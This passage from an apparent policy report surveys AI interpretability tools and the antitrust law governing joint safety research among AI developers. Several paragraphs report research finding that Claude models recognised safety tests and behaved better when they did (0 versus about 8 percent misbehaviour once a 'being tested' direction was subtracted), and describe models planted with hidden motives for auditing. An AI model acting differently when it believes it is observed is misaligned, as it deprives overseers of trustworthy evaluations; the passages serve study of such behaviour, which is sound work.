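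Gemma Scope 2 also includes transcoders. A sparse autoencoder describes the model's state at one point, whereas a transcoder approximates a step of the computation. It predicts the result of the step from the state before it, using a small number of features, so researchers can see which features lead to which. Some transcoders cover several layers at once. Google DeepMind also made versions for the models it had trained to chat, because behaviour such as refusing a harmful request appears mostly in those models.

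Researchers had used the first set to study why models produce false statements, to uncover information hidden in a model and to train safer models. Anthropic also used part of it to build its own tool.

### Anthropic's circuit tracing and Neuronpedia

In May 2025 Anthropic released software for tracing circuits. A user enters a prompt, and the software draws an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that contributed to the model's output and the links between them. The user can then change the strength of a feature and see whether the output changes. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the user could weaken the feature for Texas and check whether the model still answers Austin. The graphs show only some of the steps a model takes.

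Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) reports studies of two small open-weights models, Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. The attribution graphs for Gemma depend on transcoders from Google's Gemma Scope project. Google had paid for both the model and the transcoders, and Anthropic, a direct competitor, used them to build tools that Google could also use. Anthropic gave no figure for computing costs, but reusing the transcoders probably spared it the most expensive step.

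Most people use these tools through Neuronpedia, a website run by the nonprofit Decode Research. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025), written by Neuronpedia's founder, describes circuit tracing as the site's first collaboration with Anthropic. Visitors can create attribution graphs on the site without writing code or renting chips. Neuronpedia now offers more than five terabytes of data and lists tools from both Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

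Decode Research had two full-time staff in the 2025 tally. When Neuronpedia's team made its code public, it said that its engineers' time limited how much it could collaborate, partly because they had to check each new tool with the researchers who designed it. Two of the world's richest AI developers were thus relying on a tiny organisation to make their tools easy to use. This upkeep is cheap and helps every user, so it is an obvious candidate for shared funding.

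### Natural language autoencoders

The features in a sparse autoencoder still need interpretation, because a researcher has to work out what each one represents. In May 2026 Anthropic released a tool that describes a model's internal state in ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two modified copies of the model under study:

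1. The researchers record the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, as it processes some text.
2. One copy receives the numbers and writes a short description.
3. The other copy receives only the description and tries to reproduce the numbers.
4. Training adjusts both copies to bring the reproduced numbers closer to the originals.

A description that leaves out important information makes the numbers harder to reproduce. The researchers measured success as

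variance explained = 1 − (reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average state)

A score of 0 means no better than guessing the average, and 1 means a perfect copy. On Gemma 3 27B, the main stage of training raised the score from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. That is 576 chip-hours, which would cost about $1,700 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. The figure excludes preparatory training, failed attempts and salaries, but a university group could afford to repeat this stage.

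The tool is slow because it writes about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) for every token it examines, so a 10,000-token conversation would produce 5 million tokens of description. The descriptions can also be wrong. In one test, a description cited a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) advises reading the descriptions for recurring themes and checking important findings by other methods.

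Anthropic's staff used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language, and the tool's descriptions suggested that the model had wrongly concluded the user was a native speaker of that language. This led the team to training data in which the questions had been translated into English but the answers had not. Anthropic released the training code and finished versions of the tool for some open-weights models. Anyone can try the tool on Gemma 27B and Llama 70B through Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* page.

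### What outsiders did with the lens

Anthropic also released code in 2026 for the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which reads out concepts from the middle of a model's computation. Anthropic had used the lens to argue that Claude has an internal workspace for deliberate reasoning, separate from its more automatic processing. The company provided a demonstration on open-weights models and invited outside experts to comment.

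The resulting commentaries show some benefits of openness. Two of the commentators, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, questioned Anthropic's researchers while they were still writing the report, which changed partly in response. Another, Neel Nanda, works for Anthropic's competitor Google DeepMind and helped check the work by independently reproducing some of the findings on an open-weights model.

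In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey released an improved lens called the J++ lens. It groups similar internal states, fits a separate lens to each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor results. It also uses an improvement from the R-lens, which had appeared in a separate online post. Researchers can swap it in for the old lens without changing the rest of their experiment.

A critic of the workspace research objected that Anthropic's code shows no clear division into the expected parts when run on open-weights models. Claude might differ from those models, or the division might be less real than Anthropic thought. Outsiders cannot tell which because they cannot run the code on Claude.

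### What stays private

Other developers have also limited their releases to tools for open models. OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4 but released autoencoders only for open models. The Chinese developer of the Qwen models has released a set for its own open-weights models. The public therefore gets the method and a demonstration on a weaker model, while the developer keeps the strongest model's weights, the tools fitted to that model and most of the findings from them.

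Developers publish some findings about their private models. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to look for signs that Claude recognised a safety test without mentioning it. It found them in 16 percent of cases in a test of destructive behaviour while coding and on 26 percent of problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1 percent of ordinary conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cautioned that the percentages are useful for comparing tests, not for estimating how often Claude believed it was being tested. Researchers outside Anthropic cannot repeat the measurement on the same model.

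Private model designs also make outside research harder to judge. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a November 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, testingthewaters (2026) praised new work by Goodfire but regretted that nobody could tell whether its techniques apply to models whose designs developers keep secret. The writer expected at least some of the techniques to carry over.

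### The National Deep Inference Fabric

Open weights are of limited use to a researcher without a computer large enough to run them. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes, so it would fill ten 80-gigabyte chips just to hold it in memory. The US National Deep Inference Fabric lets many researchers send their code to one shared copy of a large open-weights model, so a university group can experiment on it without buying its own hardware.

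The system cannot reach a private model unless the owner installs it or a similar system. Bau and colleagues argued that owners could do so safely by monitoring what researchers did and limiting how much data they downloaded. In March 2025 neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offered such access.

Besides risking theft, a developer that gave researchers access would need to have their code checked and provide chips that could otherwise serve customers. Researchers would also need stable, neutral rules, which Bau and colleagues considered necessary for anyone building a business on such access. Under neutral rules, a developer could not withdraw permission because of an embarrassing finding.

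### Why developers share or withhold

The developers say they share these tools to improve safety. Google DeepMind hoped that Gemma Scope 2 would help outsiders find defences against false statements, flattery and attempts to get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic wanted more people to study language models, and asked them to improve its software. Google benefits from better safety tools even if a competitor builds them, and it doesn't have to pay volunteers.

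Sharing also helps with recruitment. Members of Anthropic's fellowship programme, which brings in outside researchers, wrote the circuit-tracing library, invented natural language autoencoders and developed the J++ lens. Such projects let a company see how someone works before hiring them. Some people in AI safety think recruitment is interpretability's main commercial benefit, because the research teaches skills that companies also need to make models more capable. Others doubt that developers fund the research for this reason. Public releases can also improve a company's reputation, and Google DeepMind said that Gemma Scope 2 was, to its knowledge, the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI developer.

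Commercial value gives a developer a reason to withhold its interpretability tools. In an information sheet for business customers, Anthropic suggested that interpretability could provide an "audit trail" for a model's output, which would be useful to banks and other heavily regulated firms. A developer that could offer this before its rivals would have something extra to sell.

Interpretability might also help rivals build more capable models. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* argues that seeing how each training technique changes a model would let developers find better techniques. If so, a method shared to make AI development safer could also speed up the race between developers. This danger is hard to measure, but it makes developers less willing to share their best methods than if interpretability improved only safety.

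Security matters most for findings about a particular model. A detailed explanation of a fault can help attackers switch off safeguards, and it might reveal the model's design or training data. Publishing a test can also spoil it, because later models may learn about it from their training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 to investigate a model with a hidden defect because Sonnet 4.6 had no knowledge of the paper describing that defect.

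A tool for an old or small model raises few of these concerns. The releases so far are therefore good evidence that developers will share general methods, but they show little about whether developers would share findings about their newest models.

### Goodfire and the commercial value of interpretability

Goodfire is trying to build a business on interpretability. Its founders expect customers to want tools for finding faults in AI models, tracing their causes and correcting them. The company's essay cites an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively. OpenAI's testers had felt that something was off before the release, and Goodfire argues that better tools might have let them find the cause.

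Goodfire also works on scientific models. It and the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, studied Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences. Goodfire found that it could recover a species' place on the tree of life from the model's internal states. It hopes such models have learned biological facts that scientists do not yet know. A drug company with no interest in AI safety might pay for those facts. In September 2025, Goodfire announced a partnership in genomic medicine.

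Anthropic is one of Goodfire's backers. OpenAI talked with Goodfire about buying it or forming a partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, and OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Goodfire.

Sceptics within AI safety doubt that expected profit is why interpretability attracts much money. One guess is that direct commercial benefits justify less than half of what AI companies spend on staff who work to prevent AI takeovers. On this view, developers pay for the research mainly because they worry about safety. The sceptics offer no spending data, and their view fits the free releases better than it fits OpenAI's interest in Goodfire. But OpenAI may have wanted help with its own security problems, and in that case its interest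 would not prove that many other customers would pay.

Developers would give up little by sharing if the sceptics are right, but they would also have little financial reason to contribute. If Goodfire is right, private investors may pay for much more research and keep more of it secret. Secrecy would become more likely if a single developer acquired Goodfire, which now works with many partners.

### Which methods deserve the money

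Researchers also disagree about what to fund. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results from using sparse autoencoders on practical tasks and made basic research on them a lower priority. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* acknowledged this change while releasing a very large new set of sparse autoencoders. The team had put substantial resources into a tool that was no longer one of its top research priorities, though outsiders might still find it useful.

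In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues illustrated their more practical approach with Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved 0 percent of the time in Anthropic's existing tests, but this was because it recognised the tests and acted accordingly. Researchers then subtracted a steering vector, a list of numbers that shifts a model's internal state in a chosen direction. With the vector for "being tested" subtracted, the model misbehaved about 8 percent of the time. The case shows that a simple tool can correct a misleading safety test without a full account of how the model works. In a talk the day after publication, Nanda said it had influenced the team's thinking.

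Anthropic later compared several tools by repeating its planted-defect exercise with an AI investigator. The model under investigation, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, had dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and the investigator had to find the motive behind them. Without access to the training data, the investigator succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time with natural language autoencoders and less than 3 percent of the time without them, even when it had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the motive.

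This is evidence against relying on sparse autoencoders alone, but the new tool still failed in at least 85 percent of attempts. It also gave no advantage when the investigator could search the early training data that contained the incriminating documents. The company that invented the tool also chose the one artificial defect used in the test.

In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* challenged the main reason for training sparse autoencoders, the belief that models pack unrelated concepts into each neuron. A famous neuron in an early image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata blamed weak research tools and flaws in that model's design. After ordinary design improvements, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, up from almost none. Cammarata calls the wider claim a working hypothesis,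 and other researchers have responded with both praise and scepticism.

If neurons are this readable, researchers could study them directly and avoid much of the expense of projects like Gemma Scope. Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested this idea on open-weights models in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, as part of Anthropic's fellowship programme. Selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods, and neurons also helped an investigator find hidden behaviours. Neurons therefore look like a cheap and useful starting point.

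By December 2026, Lindsey described the Anthropic team as concentrating on detecting bad intentions that a model does not state and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. The team also continued basic research on how models think and how the effects of training carry over to new situations. However, Cammarata's results give some reason to return to the older aim of understanding whole networks.

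If a consortium had committed in 2024 to fund sparse autoencoders for five years, it would have missed most of these developments. A consortium could reduce that risk by funding competing methods and comparing them on the same tests, including some that none of the teams designed.

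## Antitrust law on joint research by competitors

Agreements between competitors draw scrutiny under antitrust law because companies that meet to plan research could also agree to raise prices or stop competing on quality. Joint research is usually lawful in the United States and the European Union, but an agreement to slow the development of AI models may not be.

### How courts judge agreements between rivals

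Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on the subject, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts don't apply the words literally. They condemn a few types of agreement "per se", without asking whether the companies had good reasons, including agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

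Good intentions do not make a prohibited type of agreement legal. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) gives the example of two AI developers that agree not to sell their safest models below a certain price, so that both can afford safety research. A court could treat that as ordinary price fixing. Members of an interpretability consortium could therefore agree on their dues, but not on how much extra to charge customers to cover them.

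The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can bring antitrust cases. Customers and competitors can also sue, and they normally receive three times their losses if they win.

### The National Cooperative Research Act

Supporters of the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 argued that the threat of antitrust lawsuits was holding back American technology. The act requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason. It also limits private damages to actual losses if the venture has notified the government. If customers prove losses of $50 million, a venture that has given notice owes them $50 million plus interest and legal costs, instead of $150 million. SEMATECH registered under the act.

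Congress extended the act to joint production in 1993. The limit on damages applies to production only if the main factories are in the United States and the owners' home countries treat American firms fairly. A 2004 amendment added organisations that develop technical standards, but not the companies that take part in them.

The act defines a joint venture broadly, covering theoretical analysis, experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information, so interpretability research fits easily. A venture may also run its own laboratory and license its results. However, Felstead points out that the rule-of-reason provision protects people who are "making or performing a contract", so an informal understanding between developers might not qualify.

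To limit the damages they could owe, members must notify both the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing a written agreement. They must name the members, describe the venture's nature and objectives, and report later changes in membership. The government then publishes a short notice that makes the venture's existence public, though members can keep their technical plans confidential.

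The act does not cover everything that members might do together. Its definition of a joint venture excludes:

- exchanging information about costs, prices, sales or marketing that the research does not reasonably require
- restricting how members market or supply their products, with limited exceptions
- dividing markets between competitors
- restricting members' other research, unless this is reasonably necessary to protect confidential information or the venture's results

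Because of the last exclusion, an interpretability consortium that wants the act's protection should leave its members free to run their own teams. In the economic models, firms that set budgets jointly sometimes do less research than they would separately, and banning private projects would be an obvious way to reduce research.

Registration does not exempt the members from antitrust law. The government can still sue them, and a court can find them liable under the rule of reason and order them to stop.

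### Federal guidance since 2024

From 2000 to 2024, companies could also consult the Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors, in which the Justice Department and the FTC explained how they would assess joint projects. The guidelines included "safety zones" for collaborations that the agencies presumed lawful. One covered collaborations whose members had a combined market share of 20 percent or less. Another covered joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes.

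Felstead doubts that either safety zone would have helped leading AI developers. This is probably true for research on building models, where few companies can compete. Interpretability research is less concentrated, and Goodfire, university groups and nonprofits might have counted as independent efforts, at least for work on open-weights models.

The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. The FTC said the guidelines were no longer reliable and encouraged businesses to review the statutes and court decisions instead. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chair, dissented.

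In February 2026 the agencies asked the public whether they should issue new guidance and what it should cover, according to the law firm Wiley's *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance* (2026). The FTC listed information sharing, joint licensing and algorithmic pricing among the possible topics. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) asked antitrust experts what the new version should address. They appear not to have issued a replacement by early December. Developers can therefore consult the 1984 act and court decisions, but they have no current general statement of how the agencies would judge a joint project.

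### The European Union's exemption

The European Union has a more detailed rule, Regulation 2023/1066, which exempts many research agreements from the EU's ban on anticompetitive agreements. It is in force from 1 July 2023 until 30 June 2035. It covers research that companies do together and research that one company pays another to do. Companies do not have to register to use the exemption.

All parties must have full access to the final results for further research and for commercial use, although universities and research institutes may accept access for research only. If the parties will use the results separately, each must also give the others access to any background knowledge that is indispensable for that use.

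If any of the parties compete with one another, their combined market share must not exceed 25 percent when they sign. The exemption then lasts as long as the research. If the parties also exploit the results jointly, it continues for seven years after the first resulting product goes on sale, and then for as long as their combined share stays at or below 25 percent. Parties that do not compete face no share limit until those seven years are over.

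If regulators regarded interpretability tools as an improvement to AI models, they would look at the members' share of the market for models, and a group containing OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would probably exceed the 25 percent limit. If they regarded the tools as a new kind of product with no existing market, the limit would probably not apply. A group above the limit may still be acting lawfully, but it has to assess for itself whether its agreement complies with the law.

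Some terms remove the exemption from the entire agreement, including those that fix prices, limit output or sales, or stop a party from doing independent research in an unrelated field. Developers that added a limit on model development to a research contract could therefore lose the exemption for the research as well.

### Paying universities or sharing a laboratory

A fund that pays universities, as SRC does, carries little antitrust risk because members keep their own research teams and still compete on products, and outsiders can read the results. The main danger is that in meetings to choose topics, a representative who explains why a question is urgent might reveal what the company's next model can do or when it will be released. An independent manager could reduce this risk by collecting each company's requests privately, as the Structural Genomics Consortium's managers do.

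A shared laboratory brings rivals' engineers into daily contact, so it needs stricter rules about what they discuss. If the laboratory publishes everything, outsiders cannot complain that members are keeping an essential tool from them. Publication also largely meets the EU's condition on access to results. The SNP Consortium's members released their data publicly partly to avoid antitrust trouble.

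Work on unreleased models would be harder to defend than work on open-weights models, because access to a private model could let a competitor infer commercial plans. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, but only on models that were already public. Fear of regulators may have been the reason, as Felstead (2026) suggests in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, but ordinary commercial secrecy would explain the restriction just as well.

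A court might also ask whether the laboratory had replaced its members' separate teams, leaving fewer independent attempts to solve the same problem. Members that lent staff to the laboratory would have to avoid agreeing not to hire one another's researchers, since such an agreement can itself be illegal.

### Limiting the pace of development

An agreement that also limits how fast members develop their models carries far more legal risk than joint funding alone. Customers would wait longer for better models, and a court could see this as a restriction of output, which it may condemn without weighing the reasons for it. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 would not help much, because it excludes most agreements that restrict what members supply.

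Even under the rule of reason, safety might not count as a justification. In 1978 a professional society that had stopped engineers from competing on price argued before the Supreme Court that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The court rejected this defence because courts judge a restraint by its effect on competition, not by whether competition is good. Better interpretability tools can make models more reliable, which counts as a benefit under the rule of reason, but a promise to wait offers customers no comparable benefit.

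The legal risk also depends on the form of the arrangement. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett described four ways for developers to stop work after a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and Felstead assessed the legal risk of each.

| Arrangement | What developers do | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
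| Pausing contract | They promise one another to pause | Considerable, because a court may see a restriction of output |
| Shared auditor | Each promises the same auditor to pause if any developer's model fails | Uncertain, though independent and objective tests would help |
| Legal requirement | They pause because the law requires it | None from complying |

In September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for developers to slow down, in which he wrote that some of the necessary conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company did not intend to wait for one. The next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

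On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026). They accuse the companies of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products, and seek triple damages and a court order for the companies to stop. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports the claim that paying subscribers may have been harmed as a result.

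The complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports, not leaked documents, and describes the alleged agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs also cite Amodei's remark about a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. These are only allegations, and public support for the same idea is not necessarily an agreement. But the case shows that a plaintiff can start a lawsuit using only public statements and press reports. Developers that want to fund interpretability research together would be wise to keep the funding contract, and meetings about it, separate from any talks about the pace of development.

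### Proposals to change the law

Well before the lawsuit, Anthropic told a US government agency in a 2024 submission, which Felstead quotes, that regulators should "issue guidance on permissible AI industry safety coordination" under existing law. This request to clarify the rules was more modest than the waiver Amodei later wanted.

Felstead offers two proposals for Congress. One would amend the 1984 act to allow temporary pauses in response to specific dangers, such as a newly discovered capability, through a transparent process that outsiders could review. The other would copy a 2015 law that lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar bill for risks from leading AI models, which would still let the government seek a court order against anticompetitive conduct.

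The Justice Department and the FTC could act sooner by issuing new guidelines that explicitly protect joint safety research. Developers could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge a particular plan. A letter would suit an interpretability fund because the members could submit the actual contract. But neither guidelines nor a letter would bind private plaintiffs, and a later administration could take a different view.

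### Whether joint research needs new law

Many antitrust experts think existing law is good enough. In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* published anonymous answers from its panel on whether developers should get special treatment if they agree to slow or coordinate releases. Most opposed an exemption, and the most common view was that guidance would still be useful. One expert warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. The Chamber is a business lobby that chose its own panel and gave no count of the answers, so they may not represent the profession as a whole. But the panel was considering the riskiest form of cooperation, and ordinary joint research has an even weaker case for an exemption.

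The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller similarly argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Felstead largely agrees about current law and thinks most safety collaborations would probably survive a court challenge. He worries, however, that companies may avoid lawful projects because an investigation would be expensive and embarrassing.

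Fear of antitrust law has not stopped developers from paying into the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project, or from signing an agreement to share warnings. It might be a bigger obstacle for a laboratory with a large budget and access to private models. But it doesn't explain well why developers have contributed so little to a fund that pays universities.

The campaign for a broad exemption may even have made cooperation harder. AI companies asked both Congress and regulators for permission to coordinate a slowdown, and the administration called the request "moat-digging", a phrase that implies they wanted to protect themselves from competitors (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Ferguson also questioned the companies' sincerity, because they were asking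 for more regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Another senior American official was more open, and said that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them (Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*).

### The frontier AI bills of late 2026

Three bills before Congress would create a new regulator for advanced AI in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Antitrust relief does not seem to be a main aim of any of them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three, which are the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act, and mentions no such relief. The sponsors' summary of the original FRONTIER Act, as reported in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin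 offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), covers audits, transparency and incident reports. Summaries can omit minor provisions, so the full texts might still contain some relief.

In July, Senators Banks and Schiff proposed a separate bill that would give a narrow antitrust exemption to AI developers that share information about threats, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026). As described, the exemption would cover warnings but not joint funding of research.

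The SAFE AI Act could reduce the need for an antitrust exemption for agreements to slow down. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, announced their outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Under the bill, a government body could require each company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow. This arrangement carries the least antitrust risk, because companies would be obeying the law instead of making promises to one another. However, most of the bill's measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law.

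## How the consortium designs would transfer to interpretability

Chipmakers and drug companies divided the cost, control and results of joint research in several ways. The table compares the five main consortia.

| | SEMATECH | SRC | imec | SNP Consortium | SGC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Better chipmaking equipment and shared tests | University research and trained graduates | Early manufacturing research | A public map of SNPs | Protein structures and chemical probes |
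| Contribution rule | 1% of chip revenue, between $1 million and $15 million a year | Membership fees | A fee for each programme | $3 million per company over two years | Equal fees of about $1.4 million to $2 million a year |
| Decision-maker | Member companies | Members pick topics, and advisers and SRC staff pick projects | imec runs the programmes, and companies choose which to join | A board, by majority vote | The board sets goals, and managers pick projects |
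| Rights | Two-year exclusive licence for members at first | Universities own inventions, and members get a free licence | Non-exclusive licences and some co-ownership | Public, no patents | Public, no patents |
| Reserved for payers | First orders for new equipment | Early sight of papers and contact with students | Access to results | Nothing | Confidential nominations, possibly early use of results |
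| Public share | About half until 1996 | Varies by programme | 90% in 1984, 17% by 2024 | No government money, but a charity paid about a third | Governments and charities pay, with no fixed share |
| Measured result | Members paid more after the subsidy ended, but the effect on their own research is unclear | Over 15,000 students, return unknown | Companies fund most of a $1 billion budget, return unknown | 1.4 million SNPs by the end of 2001, against a goal of 300,000 | 1,157 structures by 2011, against a goal of 1,000 |

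In every case, members earned their money from something other than the shared output. Chipmakers sold chips rather than the machines SEMATECH helped to improve, and drug companies sold drugs rather than protein structures. Members also had some say over what their money bought. Four of the consortia began with a large share of public or charitable money, and SRC has government agencies among its members.

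The consortia differed most in what they gave outsiders, but also in their fees. The SNP Consortium and the SGC published their results, and membership cost a company roughly $1 million to $2 million a year. SEMATECH charged up to $15 million, perhaps $40 million in today's money, but its members could order new equipment first. None of the five had several rivals each paying tens of millions of dollars a year for results that everyone received at the same time, which an interpretability consortium with open results and a large budget would need.

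### Agreeing on questions and counting answers

*Implementing the CHIPS Act*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists roadmapping first among SEMATECH's broad lessons for later consortia. Chipmakers had drawn up roadmaps before SEMATECH existed. Two of its former leaders, William Spencer and Tom Seidel, said that SEMATECH developed largely through planning workshops before and during its first year. The companies were therefore working out an agenda while still designing the organisation.

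AI developers could also hold workshops before they set any dues. But chipmakers could plan around the width of the smallest feature on a chip, and interpretability has no equivalent measure.

A roadmap of questions would last longer than a roadmap of methods, because methods can fall out of favour as quickly as sparse autoencoders did. One entry might set the goal that, by 2029, an outside team can find a hidden objective in a large model within two weeks, without seeing the training data. Anthropic and Google DeepMind could both support that goal while disagreeing about how to reach it. They might agree less easily on how much to spend on long-term questions, since their interpretability teams have both moved towards work with quicker results.

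A question like this also gives the consortium results it can count. According to the Federation of American Scientists' memo, NIST, the US standards agency, could develop standard measures of interpretability, though this may be premature. The memo also expresses doubt that officials could rank companies' efforts from required disclosures alone about how they use interpretability before a release. Planted defects are a more practical starting point, because the testers know the right answer.

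The tests would have to include many models. If a testing team plants defects in 20 models and the investigators find them in 12, the success rate is 60 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 39 to 78 percent. With 60 successes in 100 models, the interval is 50 to 69 percent. Distinguishing a tool with a 60 percent success rate from one with a 50 percent rate could take several hundred models per tool.

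A set of several hundred test models with planted defects would be a good joint purchase. Every developer needs one, and none is likely to win customers by having a better one. But it would measure progress less reliably than the SNP Consortium's count of markers did, because methods that work on planted defects may not work on natural ones.

### Private models and capability gains

None of the five consortia had to arrange access to private models. The closest comparison is the SGC, which searched companies' collections of compounds and showed academic scientists only the few they needed, but an interpretability researcher often has to run experiments on a whole model. A fund limited to open-weights models could pay for new methods, but it could not check whether they work on the private models that many people rely on. Members would therefore have to promise access in the same contract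 that sets their dues.

Results could also help developers build more capable models. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues call this problem "safety-capability entanglement" in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. They point out that some safety measures may advance capabilities and others may need advanced capabilities to work. Sharing safety research can then conflict with efforts to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading.

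The Federation of American Scientists' memo gives examples, although it presents them as benefits. Developers can already edit a model to correct outdated facts or make it forget some of its training data, but both procedures tend to make the model worse at other things. Interpretability could reduce that damage, which would make the model safer in some uses and also a better product.

The earlier consortia aimed partly to help their whole industry move faster, so they offer little guidance on how to avoid doing that. An interpretability consortium could fund methods for detecting hidden objectives before methods for editing or training models. This would only partly solve the problem, because finding the cause of a fault often shows how to fix it. Members would also need to decide in advance who could delay a publication, and for how long.

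### Paying for results that rivals can use

Companies' legal duties and public statements give some clues about whether they would pay. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its stock market filing, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. It must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors could therefore defend paying for research that competitors also use, but the duty doesn't specify how much to spend.

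Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) read the filing less hopefully in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluding that the company would not slow the pace of development alone and was playing down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. A document written for investors may understate that willingness. Slowing down would also cost Anthropic far more than research dues would. If its main worry is that rivals will not do their share, a contract that binds all the developers would help.

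Developers' existing payments are better evidence. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, and each Frontier Model Forum member may pay roughly $500,000 a year. These amounts are comparable to what drug companies paid for public results, but far smaller than the dues a large consortium would need.

### What a 1 percent fee would raise

SEMATECH's basic rate was 1 percent of semiconductor revenue. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $17 billion, so the same rate would cost it $170 million for the quarter, or $680 million a year. The Straits Times puts OpenAI's third-quarter revenue at $10 billion (*OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, reports its AI business separately, and EconoTimes puts that segment's revenue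 at $7.56 billion (*SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex*, 2026).

| Developer | Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | 1% for the quarter | 1% at a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $17.0 billion | $170 million | $680 million |
| OpenAI | $10.0 billion | $100 million | $400 million |
| SpaceX's AI business | $7.56 billion | $76 million | $302 million |
| Total | $34.6 billion | $346 million | $1.38 billion |

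The table leaves out Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, whose revenue from AI models is hard to separate from the rest of their business. The three figures it includes are not fully comparable. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains in *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) that Anthropic counts sales made through cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of these sales. If a customer paid $100 through a partner that kept $20, Anthropic might owe dues on $100 and OpenAI on $80.

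SpaceX's figure has a different problem because it includes income from leasing computing power. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, mentions reported deals with Anthropic and Google. If Anthropic spends part of its revenue on SpaceX's chips, both companies would pay dues on the same money. A consortium would need to define revenue itself, deducting partners' shares and excluding computing leases.

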